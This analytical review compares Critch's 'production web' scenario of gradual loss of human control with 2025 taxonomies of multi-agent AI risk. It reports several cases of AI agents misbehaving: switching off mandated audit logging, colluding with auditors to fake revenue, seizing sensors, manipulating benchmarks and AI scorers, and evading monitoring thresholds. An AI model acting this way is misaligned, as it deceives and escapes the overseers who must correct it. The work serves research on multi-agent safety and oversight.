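Chidichimo comes closer to measuring the kind of robustness in Critch's second condition. Agents in a simulated software deployment exchanged reports under a rule that audit logging must stay on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Chidichimo then removed messages and reran the decisions, counting a message as necessary if the decision lost support without it and sufficient if it supported the decision by itself.

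Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, 61% involved redundant messages, meaning that any one of several was enough, so none was necessary. Removing only the most necessary message in these cases left a violation rate of 93%. Removing the whole set of messages that Chidichimo's method selected reduced the rate across all 485 cases from 98% to 9%. A harmful result can therefore persist despite interference with one contributor because others provide the same support, even if they have no collective goal.

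### Firms as agents and markets as systems

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with complementary skills, rather than as the single system that most AI safety methods assume. One agent could, for example, produce a financial analysis by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. All five researchers work at Google DeepMind, and two also contributed to the 2025 report.

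Tomašev and colleagues distinguish group agents from systems. A group agent, such as a corporation, acts as a coherent entity and may have aims that its members lack. In a system such as a financial market, participants follow their own incentives, and prices combine their decisions into a result no participant could achieve alone. The researchers think AI agents may form both kinds of collective, creating fully automated firms that then trade in agent economies.

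This distinction describes the production web better than a single yes-or-no answer about whether it is an agent. Each company has management that directs its software and robots towards some objective, so it is a plausible group agent. The web has suppliers, customers and prices but no management, so it is a system. It could become a group agent if the companies began making decisions jointly.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to monitor patchwork intelligence that doesn't depend on this distinction. They don't expect it to arrive at a clear moment, so they would track the tasks that groups of agents can routinely complete but individual members cannot. They would also map interactions between agents to find stable, closely connected clusters, especially where problem-solving ability suddenly jumps or resources accumulate. Some of the indicators should stay hidden, because advanced agents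 would probably learn to remain just below any threshold they knew about.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators can supervise transactions more easily than opaque reasoning. Their argument assumes a controlled market with tamper-proof records, agents whose identities are tied to legal owners, and automatic halts. Critch's companies develop in the open economy, where auditors lose the records they rely on. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with their proposal: an agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel for those effects can also let harm out.

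A map of interactions would probably show the production web at step 3, when automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other. But carmakers and their parts suppliers also form stable, closely connected clusters. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have to track whether the goods ever reach a person.

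## Where do the closed economy and the loss of oversight fit?

The 2025 taxonomy has no single heading for an economy that stops serving people, or for institutions that can no longer supervise it. Step 3, in which automated firms trade mainly with each other, falls mostly under network effects. Step 5, in which boards, regulators and courts lose oversight, is spread across information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics and a later chapter on what the risks imply for safety, governance and ethics.

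### Why automated firms might choose each other

A network consists of nodes, such as people or companies, and connections between them, such as contracts or messages. Network effects are consequences of how the nodes connect. As AI systems replace people at the nodes, Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become faster and more densely connected, and also larger, because software is easy to copy.

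The term "network rewiring" refers to changes in who deals with whom. AI systems may come to deal with each other more than with people because other AI systems are more available, faster, cheaper or more compatible, or simply because of bias. In one harmless case, bots meant to enliven an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human members.

This is close to step 3, since automated companies in Critch and Russell's version also prefer each other because of speed. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems could become more central to the network than anyone intended, that resources or power could end up unequally distributed, and that the network's behaviour could change suddenly. Their discussion of rewiring doesn't consider a group of firms that no longer needs anyone else.

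A preference for automated partners isn't enough to create such a group. A firm that buys 99% of its supplies from automated companies still depends on humans if the last 1% is an essential part that only a human workshop can make. Suppose each of the five sectors in Critch's web independently has the same chance of containing a fully automated supplier. If that chance is 50%, the probability that all five have one is 3%. At 80% the probability is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

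The chance of a closed economy therefore stays low for most of the process and then rises quickly. This resembles a phase transition, in which a gradual change in a network triggers an abrupt shift in the behavior of the whole network. Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring the proportion of interactions that are between AI systems, but this proportion could rise steadily without any sign that the last missing supplier had just appeared.

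### Do AI systems prefer AI-written text?

As evidence of bias, Hammond and colleagues cite an early version of *AI–AI bias*, a study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues that the journal PNAS published in July 2025. Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between two items, one described by a human and the other by a model. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour the first option.

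A model might choose AI-written text because the text is better. To check this, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written version.

| Author of the AI text | Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
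| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products and disappears for films described by GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary because the sample is small. They also note that the models' tendency to choose the first option may hide part of their preference, since a model that always did so would choose AI text exactly half the time.

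*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used 21,828 choices from the same study to test whether models particularly like their own writing. The analysis accounted for how much each author's text appealed to all the models and how much each model liked AI text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. The models seem to share a taste for AI-written text, whichever model wrote it.

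In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) examined whether language models favour text that resembles their own output. According to a University of Maryland summary (2026), models that screen job applicants may systematically prefer résumés they generated themselves.

The difference matters for step 3. If models have similar preferences, companies that run rival brands of management software could still favour each other over human-run firms. But if each model prefers its own text, the automated economy might split into blocs, each of which would need suppliers in all five sectors before it could do without people.

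The models that Laurito and colleagues tested are now old, however, and the bias is towards AI-written text rather than AI-run companies, so a human-run firm can get the same advantage by having an AI write its advertisements. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax", and expect it if AI remains mainly an assistant. In their more speculative scenario, autonomous agents trade on their own account and gradually marginalise human participants. In Critch's story, speed alone is enough to shut out human-run firms, but a bias could keep them out even if they became as fast as their rivals.

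### An economy that is open in one direction

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct way to classify step 3. They describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify it by whether it was designed or arose spontaneously, and by how permeable it is, meaning how far events inside can influence the outside and vice versa. A spontaneous, fully permeable sandbox would amount to AI agents taking part in the human economy. Without a change of course, the researchers expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident and think it will probably be permeable.

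The production web is clearly spontaneous, but its permeability is harder to judge. By step 6 it has a huge influence on people, since it supplies their basic needs. People have very little influence on it, because they don't work in it, it doesn't need their orders, and their lawsuits fail. The web is therefore permeable from the inside out but nearly impermeable from the outside in. A single scale can't show this difference. Averaging the two directions would put the web next to an ordinary market that is partly open both ways.

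Tomašev and colleagues mostly see insulation as protection, because it can stop a crisis among agents from spreading to the human economy. They suggest that agents might use their own currency, possibly with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. The companies in version 1a also adopt purely digital currencies, which leaves the auditors without their paper trail. Whether a separate currency protects the human economy or weakens oversight depends largely on human control of the exchange.

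They also warn that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, so many actors must coordinate to change it. Countries in version 1c face this problem when they try to regulate the web.

### What shopping agents do now

AI agents already shop on people's behalf, but people still do nearly all the buying. More than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose on Black Friday 2026 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*), while agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

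Some of the resistance comes from sellers. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Muse, Meta's personal agent, as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases, but notes that retailers may not want agents on their sites. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Investors seem to expect more businesses to let agents in. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) describes businesses adapting to agents that search, text and shop for people.

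Retailers also have trouble following what the agents do. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that they can't connect agents' visits to sales, which is a very mild version of the auditors' problem in step 5.

This wouldn't be a closed economy even if agents placed every order, because people would still want the goods. Better evidence for step 3 would be automated manufacturers buying their materials and machines from other automated companies, but retail figures don't measure those purchases.

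### Records that people cannot read

An information asymmetry exists when interacting agents know different amounts about something that matters to their joint action. In the standard example, the seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer doesn't, so a buyer who can't trust the seller may refuse even a good car. AI agents may also mislead others deliberately. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent, trained to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

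Step 5 looks similar, since board members no longer know whom their companies serve. One remedy in the 2025 report is to make private information easier to disclose and verify. If every company could prove how safe its plans were, the safest would do so to stand out. The next safest would then do the same to avoid being grouped with worse companies, and so on until only the most dangerous stayed silent, a process economists call "unravelling".

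Unravelling requires someone who can understand what the companies disclose. In version 1c of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, governments demand regular, detailed reports and still lose control. Hammond and colleagues recognise that information can be too complex to pass on, or that a decision may come too quickly for anyone to explain. These problems describe the auditors' difficulty better than the used-car market example does, although the report discusses them mainly as problems between agents that share a goal.

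"Asymmetry" may also be the wrong word, because it implies that one party is informed. A car seller knows about the car, but a production web company's objective is a set of trained parameters, and nothing in the stories suggests that its own software could explain them. The company may know as little as the regulator about what the company is pursuing.

Reports can also lose accuracy before they reach a reader. In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. A spending report in version 1c might similarly pass through the company's software, the bank's and the regulator's before a person saw it. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence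 of how much accuracy today's models would lose, but even small losses would add up over several rewrites.

Tomašev and colleagues propose signed digital credentials that would let auditors check an agent's record, which could restore much of the paper trail. However, a credential for completing a transaction proves only that the trade went through. It doesn't show whether the trade benefited anyone outside the closed economy. Their proposed "proof of personhood", which verifies that an account belongs to a unique human, may be more useful here. They intend it to stop people from claiming benefits under false identities, but a regulator could adapt it to estimate how much of the web's output reaches human buyers.

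### Why a sudden crash is a poor model

Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another and the results become hard to predict or control. The main example in the 2025 report is the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market. For 15 minutes, trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. According to later studies that Hammond and colleagues cite, high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but didn't cause it.

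Tomašev and colleagues stress how fast the crash happened. Competition forces traders to use agents that act much faster than their human overseers, who then struggle to react when something goes wrong. Production web companies likewise abandon human-run banks because those banks are too slow. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that real-time human oversight of agent markets will often be impossible, so people need to put safeguards in place beforehand.

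People may fail to stop an automated system's mistake even when they have time to react. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. The board members in step 5 have far more time but no better way to check the software.

In other respects the flash crash is a poor guide to step 5. Everyone could see prices collapse, whereas the production web's customers see goods getting cheaper. Stock exchanges can also use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. A similar rule for oversight could halt automation whenever the share of business decisions that people review falls by more than 5% in a month. But if the share fell by 2% every month, the rule would never take effect, and the share would drop to 30% of its starting level after five years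 and 9% after ten.

A minimum level of human review would catch this decline, but someone would have to measure the level of review and enforce the minimum during an economic boom.

Critch and Russell give two slower examples that fit step 5 better. Small amounts of lead in food can gradually damage mental health even though nobody notices the lead in any one meal, and regulators prevent this by testing food. People built the fossil fuel industry, but it is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places.

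The production web's feedback also differs from that of a market crash. In a crash, falling prices can trigger more selling, which pushes prices further from their normal level. Critch's control loop corrects deviations, such as a firm slowing down to consult people. Hammond and colleagues define feedback broadly enough to include both kinds, but their remedies, such as enforced pauses and a return to earlier strategies, are designed for unstable systems. The production web is dangerous because it is stable, so a pause would delay it, but the same pressure would resume afterwards.

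Sudden change could still play a part. A footnote in the 2025 report cites models in which a slow system with a few fast elements shifts dramatically. Such a shift might occur when the last of the five sectors gains an automated supplier, even if the loss of oversight takes years.

### Courts that find no harm

Hammond and colleagues want better ways to divide credit and blame when several AI systems make a decision together. They discuss the problem of diffused accountability under ethics, and legal liability under governance.

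They identify two problems with liability. The first arises even with a single agent. The law often holds people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and the developer and the user may both have had no reason to expect the harm. The second is how to divide responsibility when several agents contributed. Existing law may help here through joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one of the responsible parties.

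In Critch's story, the case fails before either problem comes up, because goods are so cheap that the court sees no harm to divide among the companies. Even perfect records of what each company contributed wouldn't change that. If the law treated the loss of human control as a harm, claimants would face both problems Hammond and colleagues describe.

The story's legal argument has a gap, though. The consumer welfare standard applies to competition law, and a farmer can generally sue a steel company for poisoning his river, whatever the price of steel. Critch's explanation is most convincing for the period before any physical damage, when people are losing control but have no injury to sue over.

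### The passage on "loss of control"

The 2025 report comes closest to naming the outcome of step 5 in one sentence of its chapter on implications, under the heading "Correlated and Compounding Failures". Hammond and colleagues write that the failures of interconnected agents may become correlated and lead to systemic risks, including an eventual "loss of control". For this they cite Critch and Russell's taxonomy, a 2019 book by Russell and a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

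Failures are correlated when many agents fail in the same way, for instance because they all run on the same model. The production web is vulnerable to this, since variants of one algorithm manage companies in nearly every industry. But the software does what its buyers want, and does it well, so a shared fault doesn't cause step 5.

"Compounding" fits better. Hammond and colleagues warn that minor safety problems may be tolerable in isolation but add up in ways that inspecting a single agent wouldn't reveal. Each handover of control in the story is also tolerable on its own, whether a manager delegates a task or a company changes its bank. Most of these handovers wouldn't count as minor safety problems, because they make the company faster or cheaper to run.

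Critch and Russell's summary of the story begins with AI spreading because it benefited its users. Their work supports the claim that people could lose control, but in their story people lose much of it while the technology is working as its users hoped.

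## What do the categories leave out?

Hammond and colleagues do not classify the production web themselves, so the table gives a reader's judgement of how well their categories describe each step. A category is a close fit if it covers the step as Critch describes it, and a partial fit if it covers only some of the step or needs an extra assumption. "Absent" means that none of the ten categories covers the step.

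| Step | Nearest category | Fit | What the category misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms adopt management software | Selection pressures | Close | Very little |
| 2. Firms that automate less fall behind | Conflict; selection pressures | Partial | Conflict needs human owners as players, and selection has to act on firms |
| 3. Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Network effects | Partial | A group of firms that needs nobody else |
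| 4. Real objectives are opaque trained parameters | None | Absent | Single-system alignment is out of scope |
| 5. Boards, regulators and courts lose their grip | Information asymmetries; destabilising dynamics | Partial | A slow loss of oversight during a boom |
| 6. Dependence and defences make shutdown impossible | Network effects | Partial | Needs and defences that rule out a shutdown |
| 7. Resources humans need run out | Conflict | Partial | Users who lose nothing when the resource is gone |

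Most of the story has a place somewhere, but the table can't show how one step leads to the next.

### The order of events

Hammond and colleagues' table of case studies ticks the categories that each case involves but doesn't show the order of events. If people first ran short of farmland and then automated their companies to cope, the ticks could be the same as for Critch's story, but people would know about the shortage before they depended on the companies.

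Critch argues that some of the order of events doesn't matter, such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. But it does matter that people become certain the companies' objectives threaten them only after they have come to rely on the companies for basic needs. If they found out before then, they could stop the companies with much less harm.

Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report does include an example of a sequence, in which an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a lack of trust keeps the parties from resolving it. Each stage makes an existing dispute worse, so the parties have a reason to want help from the beginning. But the early stages of the production web make most people better off, so they have little reason to intervene while it is still easy.

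### Replacing the participants

Hammond and colleagues' risk factors are largely independent of the agents' goals. Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) goes further, because it is also independent of which agents are involved.

To prevent many agents from failing in the same way, Hammond and colleagues suggest diversifying the agents and the models that run them. If one faulty model manages a thousand companies, moving half of them to another model protects that half from the fault, but not from competitive pressure. A company that stops to consult people loses orders whichever model it uses, so companies with quite different software would end up behaving alike.

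Hammond and colleagues come closest to proposing a test of Critch's idea in their research directions for emergent agency. They ask how robust undesirable group behaviour is, and how it depends on the agents' diversity, their individual abilities and how much they compete. Researchers could simulate a small economy, keep replacing its members and check whether it still drifts towards full automation. The pricing experiment that replaced colluding agents with fresh copies did something similar on a tiny scale.

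### Dependence and depletion

The report's case study of a system that people can't stop is Perimeter, also called "Dead Hand". The Soviet Union built it during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. Once triggered, there would be little chance to override it. Hammond and colleagues use it to show the danger of credible commitments, since a threat deters less if someone can call it off.

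Nobody in the production web makes a commitment of this kind. In version 1c, people ask their governments for a shutdown, but other people need the companies to survive. The sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "tightly coupled" systems explains step 6 better. The parts of these systems depend on each other so closely that trouble in one quickly reaches the others. Critch mentions Perrow's work in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* and regards building such systems as a RAAP, because engineers often fix the problems of one tight connection by adding another.

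A city might, for example, buy its food from automated farms. When a power cut threatens the harvest, the city connects the farms to an automated power company, which also offers cheap electricity to homes. Each decision is sensible, but after a few of them the city can't shut down one company without losing the services of several.

In their chapter on implications, Hammond and colleagues list "improving societal resilience" among the tasks of governance. A city that kept some farms and power stations outside the web would have more choice at step 6. This concern therefore fits under the report's discussion of governance, though it is not one of the ten categories.

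The closest category for step 7 is conflict, which doesn't distinguish losses by size or permanence. Hammond and colleagues illustrate a selfish incentive at odds with the common good with an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The restaurants lose an evening's business and can change their booking rules. The loss of breathable air would belong in the same category if the companies' owners counted as players, but nobody could reverse it.

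### People whom the economy no longer needs

People appear in the 2025 report mostly as principals who deploy agents, overseers who check them, or victims of fraud and high prices. The section on network effects begins with AI systems replacing people in networks and then examines how the networks change, while Critch is more interested in what happens to the people.

Hammond and colleagues do discuss some kinds of exclusion. They warn that collusion between algorithms could force firms in poorer regions out of the market, and list "agentic inequality" among their ethical concerns. In these cases some people end up worse off than others, whereas in the production web everyone eventually loses, including the people who own the companies.

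The fate of the owners is hard to explain under any classification based on principals and agents. A shareholder in a fully automated company is still formally its principal, and the company grows very rich, so it isn't obvious why none of this wealth goes towards keeping the shareholder alive.

### Why would a company turn against its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management assistants and DAOs were simply misaligned with their own users or owners, as in stories about a single AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later asked there why a company aligned with its shareholders would have production as its goal.

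He accepted that an aligned company would automate, join the production web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. But it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other companies worked to build factories. Its automated chief executive could also explain to the board where things were heading.

This seriously challenges the earlier example in which two firms choose whether to automate. Each owner scored 1 under full automation and 3 under human control, but the score of 1 was an assumption. If automated firms reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners might score more than 3, and there would be no dilemma.

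Critch's main reply was that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that its decisions stay close to the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree.

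Critch also gave a numerical analogy. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. Small imperfections can therefore matter a lot over many decisions if they compound and nobody corrects them. If the board restored full alignment after every thousand decisions, the figure would never fall below about 0.90. So the analogy depends on the meetings ending, which Critch expects competition to cause.

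Christiano was not persuaded that such a system had ever been well aligned. He saw a central example of misalignment in software that keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what the owner really wants. The disagreement is partly about words, since both men thought the software would drift.

Another commenter suggested a more substantial distinction, based on how much work it would take to check the software. If a small team could check it in a couple of days, it would be fair to call the software slightly misaligned and blame competition for the missing checks. If checking took a large part of the human effort that went into training it, the alignment problem would have been unsolved from the start.

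### How much do human values cost?

The two also disagreed about how much a company gives up by looking after people. Christiano compared an average owner who reinvests 99% of income with one who reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the percentage reinvested, the share falls by only about 31%. In that case, the second owner would be nearly 6,900 times richer than at the beginning and should be able to afford clean water for people.

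Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a considerable advantage early on. He argued that groups that only want power have simple, similar aims, so they may cooperate more easily than groups with complicated human values. Others who want influence will then copy or invest in them.

Christiano doubted that the companies would cooperate in this way. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would favour the seller. Critch answered that fast, creative negotiators could find deals that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies charging each other lower prices. Such deals would help explain why the web is so productive, but not why its members stop serving their owners, because companies loyal to their shareholders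 could make the same deals.

Christiano's objection is strongest against the slow versions of the story, in which owners have years to notice a problem and well-aligned software could warn them about it. Another commenter argued that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown and would have every reason to act on such warnings. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and around a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

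### The same plot with a different cause

Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* a week after Critch's post. He had written it some months earlier and considered it similar to Critch's in many ways. "Outer" alignment means that the objective used in training matches what people want.

In Christiano's story, automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. People can no longer follow what the factories do, so they judge the machines by their results. When a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, the owners correct the figures, add a large penalty to its training, install more cameras and audit the auditors. These measures work for years, but they train the machines to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, feed themselves perfect news and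 kill or disempower the humans.

Competition matters here too. For a while people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The story has its own versions of steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, yet Christiano said in the comments that every machine in it is misaligned. An observer who saw only these four steps couldn't tell which of the two stories they were in.

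If Christiano is right about the production web, much of it is a single-system alignment failure, a kind of failure Hammond and colleagues exclude. Step 2 would still belong in their report. The commenter who wrote about governments sided with Christiano but still thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch agreed with another reader that the story would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either alignment or coordination.

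Hammond and colleagues write that even capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes, and they cite Critch and Krueger among others. This sounds like the opposite of Christiano's position, but it is a claim about what can happen. Sourbut and colleagues' proof, which Hammond and colleagues also cite, shows that the worst case exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. Christiano accepted that aligned systems don't automatically bargain well, so he could agree with the general claim and still find the production web an unlikely example.

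A fast war is a more convincing example. One commenter described military systems that honestly but wrongly persuade their leaders that automatic retaliation is safe, and nobody has time to correct the mistake once fighting begins. The reply was that software trusted with nuclear weapons ought to be good at forecasting such a disaster. But even a perfectly loyal system can lack the competence to do so.

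The argument came up again when readers later reviewed Critch's post. One called it among the most important ever written on AI risk because it showed that the danger "is not about agency". Another agreed that some important problems don't involve agency, but thought that the biggest ones do and that the post distracts from them. If the second reader is right, the largest risks probably lie in the area that Hammond and colleagues openly set aside, though they added that this did not make those risks less important.

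The two areas may be hard to separate in practice. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It writes that public evidence suggests the swarm made individual agents' alignment failures worse, because agents took what their peers had already done as a reason to continue. Testing one agent alone would miss this influence, but aligning each agent better might have prevented the attack.

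### Two sets of remedies

Hammond and colleagues mostly propose testing agents together, giving them incentives to cooperate, and building infrastructure for their interactions. For example, unique identifiers would let agents acquire reputations, and secure protocols would govern how they communicate. The two sets of remedies overlap most on cooperation, since Critch also wants more cooperative ways of interacting.

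Both also propose institutional solutions. Hammond and colleagues suggest rules and norms that a community enforces collectively. Critch notes that some RAAPs are good and recommends learning from high-reliability organisations, which keep dangerous operations safe through routines that don't depend on particular people. He also endorses Clark and Hadfield's 2019 proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which would use competitive pressure to protect people.

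In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues doubt that a remedy will help if it requires changing every agent's objectives while self-interested companies develop the agents independently. This doubt counts against Critch's agent-focused remedy, which requires giving all agents a strong preference against human extinction. A plan to reduce competition has a similar weakness, because a company or country that stays out can gain an advantage.

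Critch and Hammond and colleagues differ most clearly on competitive pressure. Critch wants to reduce it to a tolerable level. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to study its effects, and they regard competition in ordinary markets as desirable. However, they also suggest limits that could weaken it in practice, including enforced pauses, gradual deployment, and caps or congestion charges on the number of agents that interact.

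If an automated company can agree a contract in one minute and a human-run company needs eight hours, the automated company is 480 times as fast. If the law made every large contract wait a further 24 hours, the times would be about 24 and 32 hours, and the automated company would be only a third faster. Hammond and colleagues propose pauses for when a system becomes unstable, but this waiting period would be permanent and would mostly serve Critch's purpose.

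Christiano's preferred remedy, making alignment less of a competitive burden, could relieve the same pressure. In the replicator model, automated firms take over much more slowly when their growth advantage is smaller. This holds whether regulators slow the fast firms down or engineers find a quicker way to keep people in charge. The engineering approach is attractive because companies would adopt it willingly.

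### What smaller pieces make possible

Critch's flash war story is only a few sentences long. Hammond and colleagues can cite an experiment on a related danger, in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight simulated nations. All five models showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. Other researchers can repeat the experiment with newer models or different instructions and might find that the result was wrong, but nobody can test a story about the whole economy this way.

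In step 3 of the production web, a group of companies can do something that none of them can do alone. Jones and colleagues (2024) showed a small-scale version of this with two language models, a capable one with more safeguards and a weaker one with fewer. Each model alone produced the requested vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, while the two together succeeded in 43%.

Another experiment is relevant to step 5, where people may turn to automated auditors. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, but it never did so when told that the scorer was human. The model is now very old, but the test is inexpensive to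 repeat.

Results like these justify much of the loss of detail. Hammond and colleagues also say that their risk factors are not exhaustive and that they prefer examples on a modest scale, so when they leave out a step, they aren't claiming that the danger is unreal, and others can fill the gap.

Splitting the story into steps also makes it possible to ask how likely it is. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have a chance of about 21%, and halving the chance of any one step would halve the total. But this calculation needs the probability of each step given all the earlier ones. An experiment on how models share a fishery can't measure that probability for step 7, because the models in it have not been through steps 1 to 6.

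## How do other taxonomies from 2025 classify the same failure?

Some steps of the production web fit Hammond and colleagues' categories badly because their report excludes single-system alignment and discusses governance in a separate chapter. Other taxonomies have different scopes. MIT's AI Risk Repository, the broadest of them, has a heading for nearly every step. Two others classify how teams of AI agents fail at their work, so they have almost no categories for the production web, in which the agents work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* matches the whole scenario more closely than any other 2025 publication, but it is not a taxonomy of agent interactions.

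### One story under eight headings

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, found through a systematic literature search and expert recommendations. Because each entry is a risk that someone has already described, the collection shows what people who write about AI worry about, not how often anything goes wrong. It draws only on documents that propose a structured classification, so Critch and Russell's taxonomy is eligible but Critch's stories are not.

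One of the AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies, the "domain taxonomy", sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Subdomain 7.6 covers multi-agent risks, and its definition closely resembles Hammond and colleagues' scheme. It includes risks from the agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and from the structure of the system, which can create cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. It does not name miscoordination. It also omits emergent agency, so nothing in it refers to a group that can do what none of its members can, as the web does when it becomes self-sufficient in step 3.

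But a risk can belong to several domains, and the production web does. The table shows where a reader might file each step.

| Step | Nearest subdomains | What the definitions miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Firms adopt management software | Loss of human agency (5.2) | Very little |
| 2. Firms that automate less fall behind | Competitive dynamics (6.4); multi-agent risks (7.6) | Firms that use AI but don't develop it |
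| 3. Automated firms trade mainly with each other | Multi-agent risks (7.6); devaluation of human effort (6.3) | An economy that needs no people |
| 4. Real objectives are opaque trained parameters | AI pursuing its own goals (7.1); lack of transparency (7.4) | Very little |
| 5. Boards, regulators and courts lose their grip | Governance failure (6.5) | Courts that apply the law and find no harm |
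| 6. Dependence and defences make shutdown impossible | Loss of human agency (5.2) | The defences, and needs that a whole society shares |
| 7. Resources humans need run out | Environmental harm (6.6) | Damage from AI-run industry, since the examples concern data centres and hardware |

Step 4 fits well here, although none of Hammond and colleagues' categories covers it. Step 5 has its own heading. In all, the steps in the story fall under eight subdomains, the same number that the average framework in the database covers.

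Slattery and colleagues put competition and the loss of human agency in different domains. They define competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or state-like actors that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition fits Armstrong and colleagues' race to build powerful AI well, and roughly fits the countries in version 1c. It doesn't fit a cement maker well, because the cement maker buys its management software from someone else and finds that it works.

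The definition of loss of human agency is broad enough to include managers who delegate key decisions to AI, but the consequences it lists are mostly personal, such as that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally enfeebled. The production web takes control from people collectively, and a retired worker with a generous package might feel free until step 6.

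Critch's main claim is that competition causes the loss of control. The repository lists them under separate headings but doesn't record that one can lead to the other. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood of risks, their severity or the interactions between them.

Their other classification, the "causal taxonomy", sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each risk gets exactly one label for each of these. Of the risks they could classify this way, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. The rest went under "other", which covers risks that arise between humans and AI as well as risks whose cause is unclear.

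The production web would also have to go under "other", because managers cause step 1 but the companies' software makes most of the decisions by step 7. Critch would probably object to asking who causes the failure, since a RAAP continues whichever agents carry out its steps. Intent is also hard to judge. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Software that can run a mine can probably predict that the mine will poison a river, so step 7 might count as intentional even though nobody wanted that outcome.

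Multi-agent risks appear in only about five of the 74 frameworks (7%), and Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks may need to give them more attention. The low share reflects how recently people began to write about these risks as a separate category. A framework without that category could still cover much of the production web under competition and governance.

### Failures inside one company

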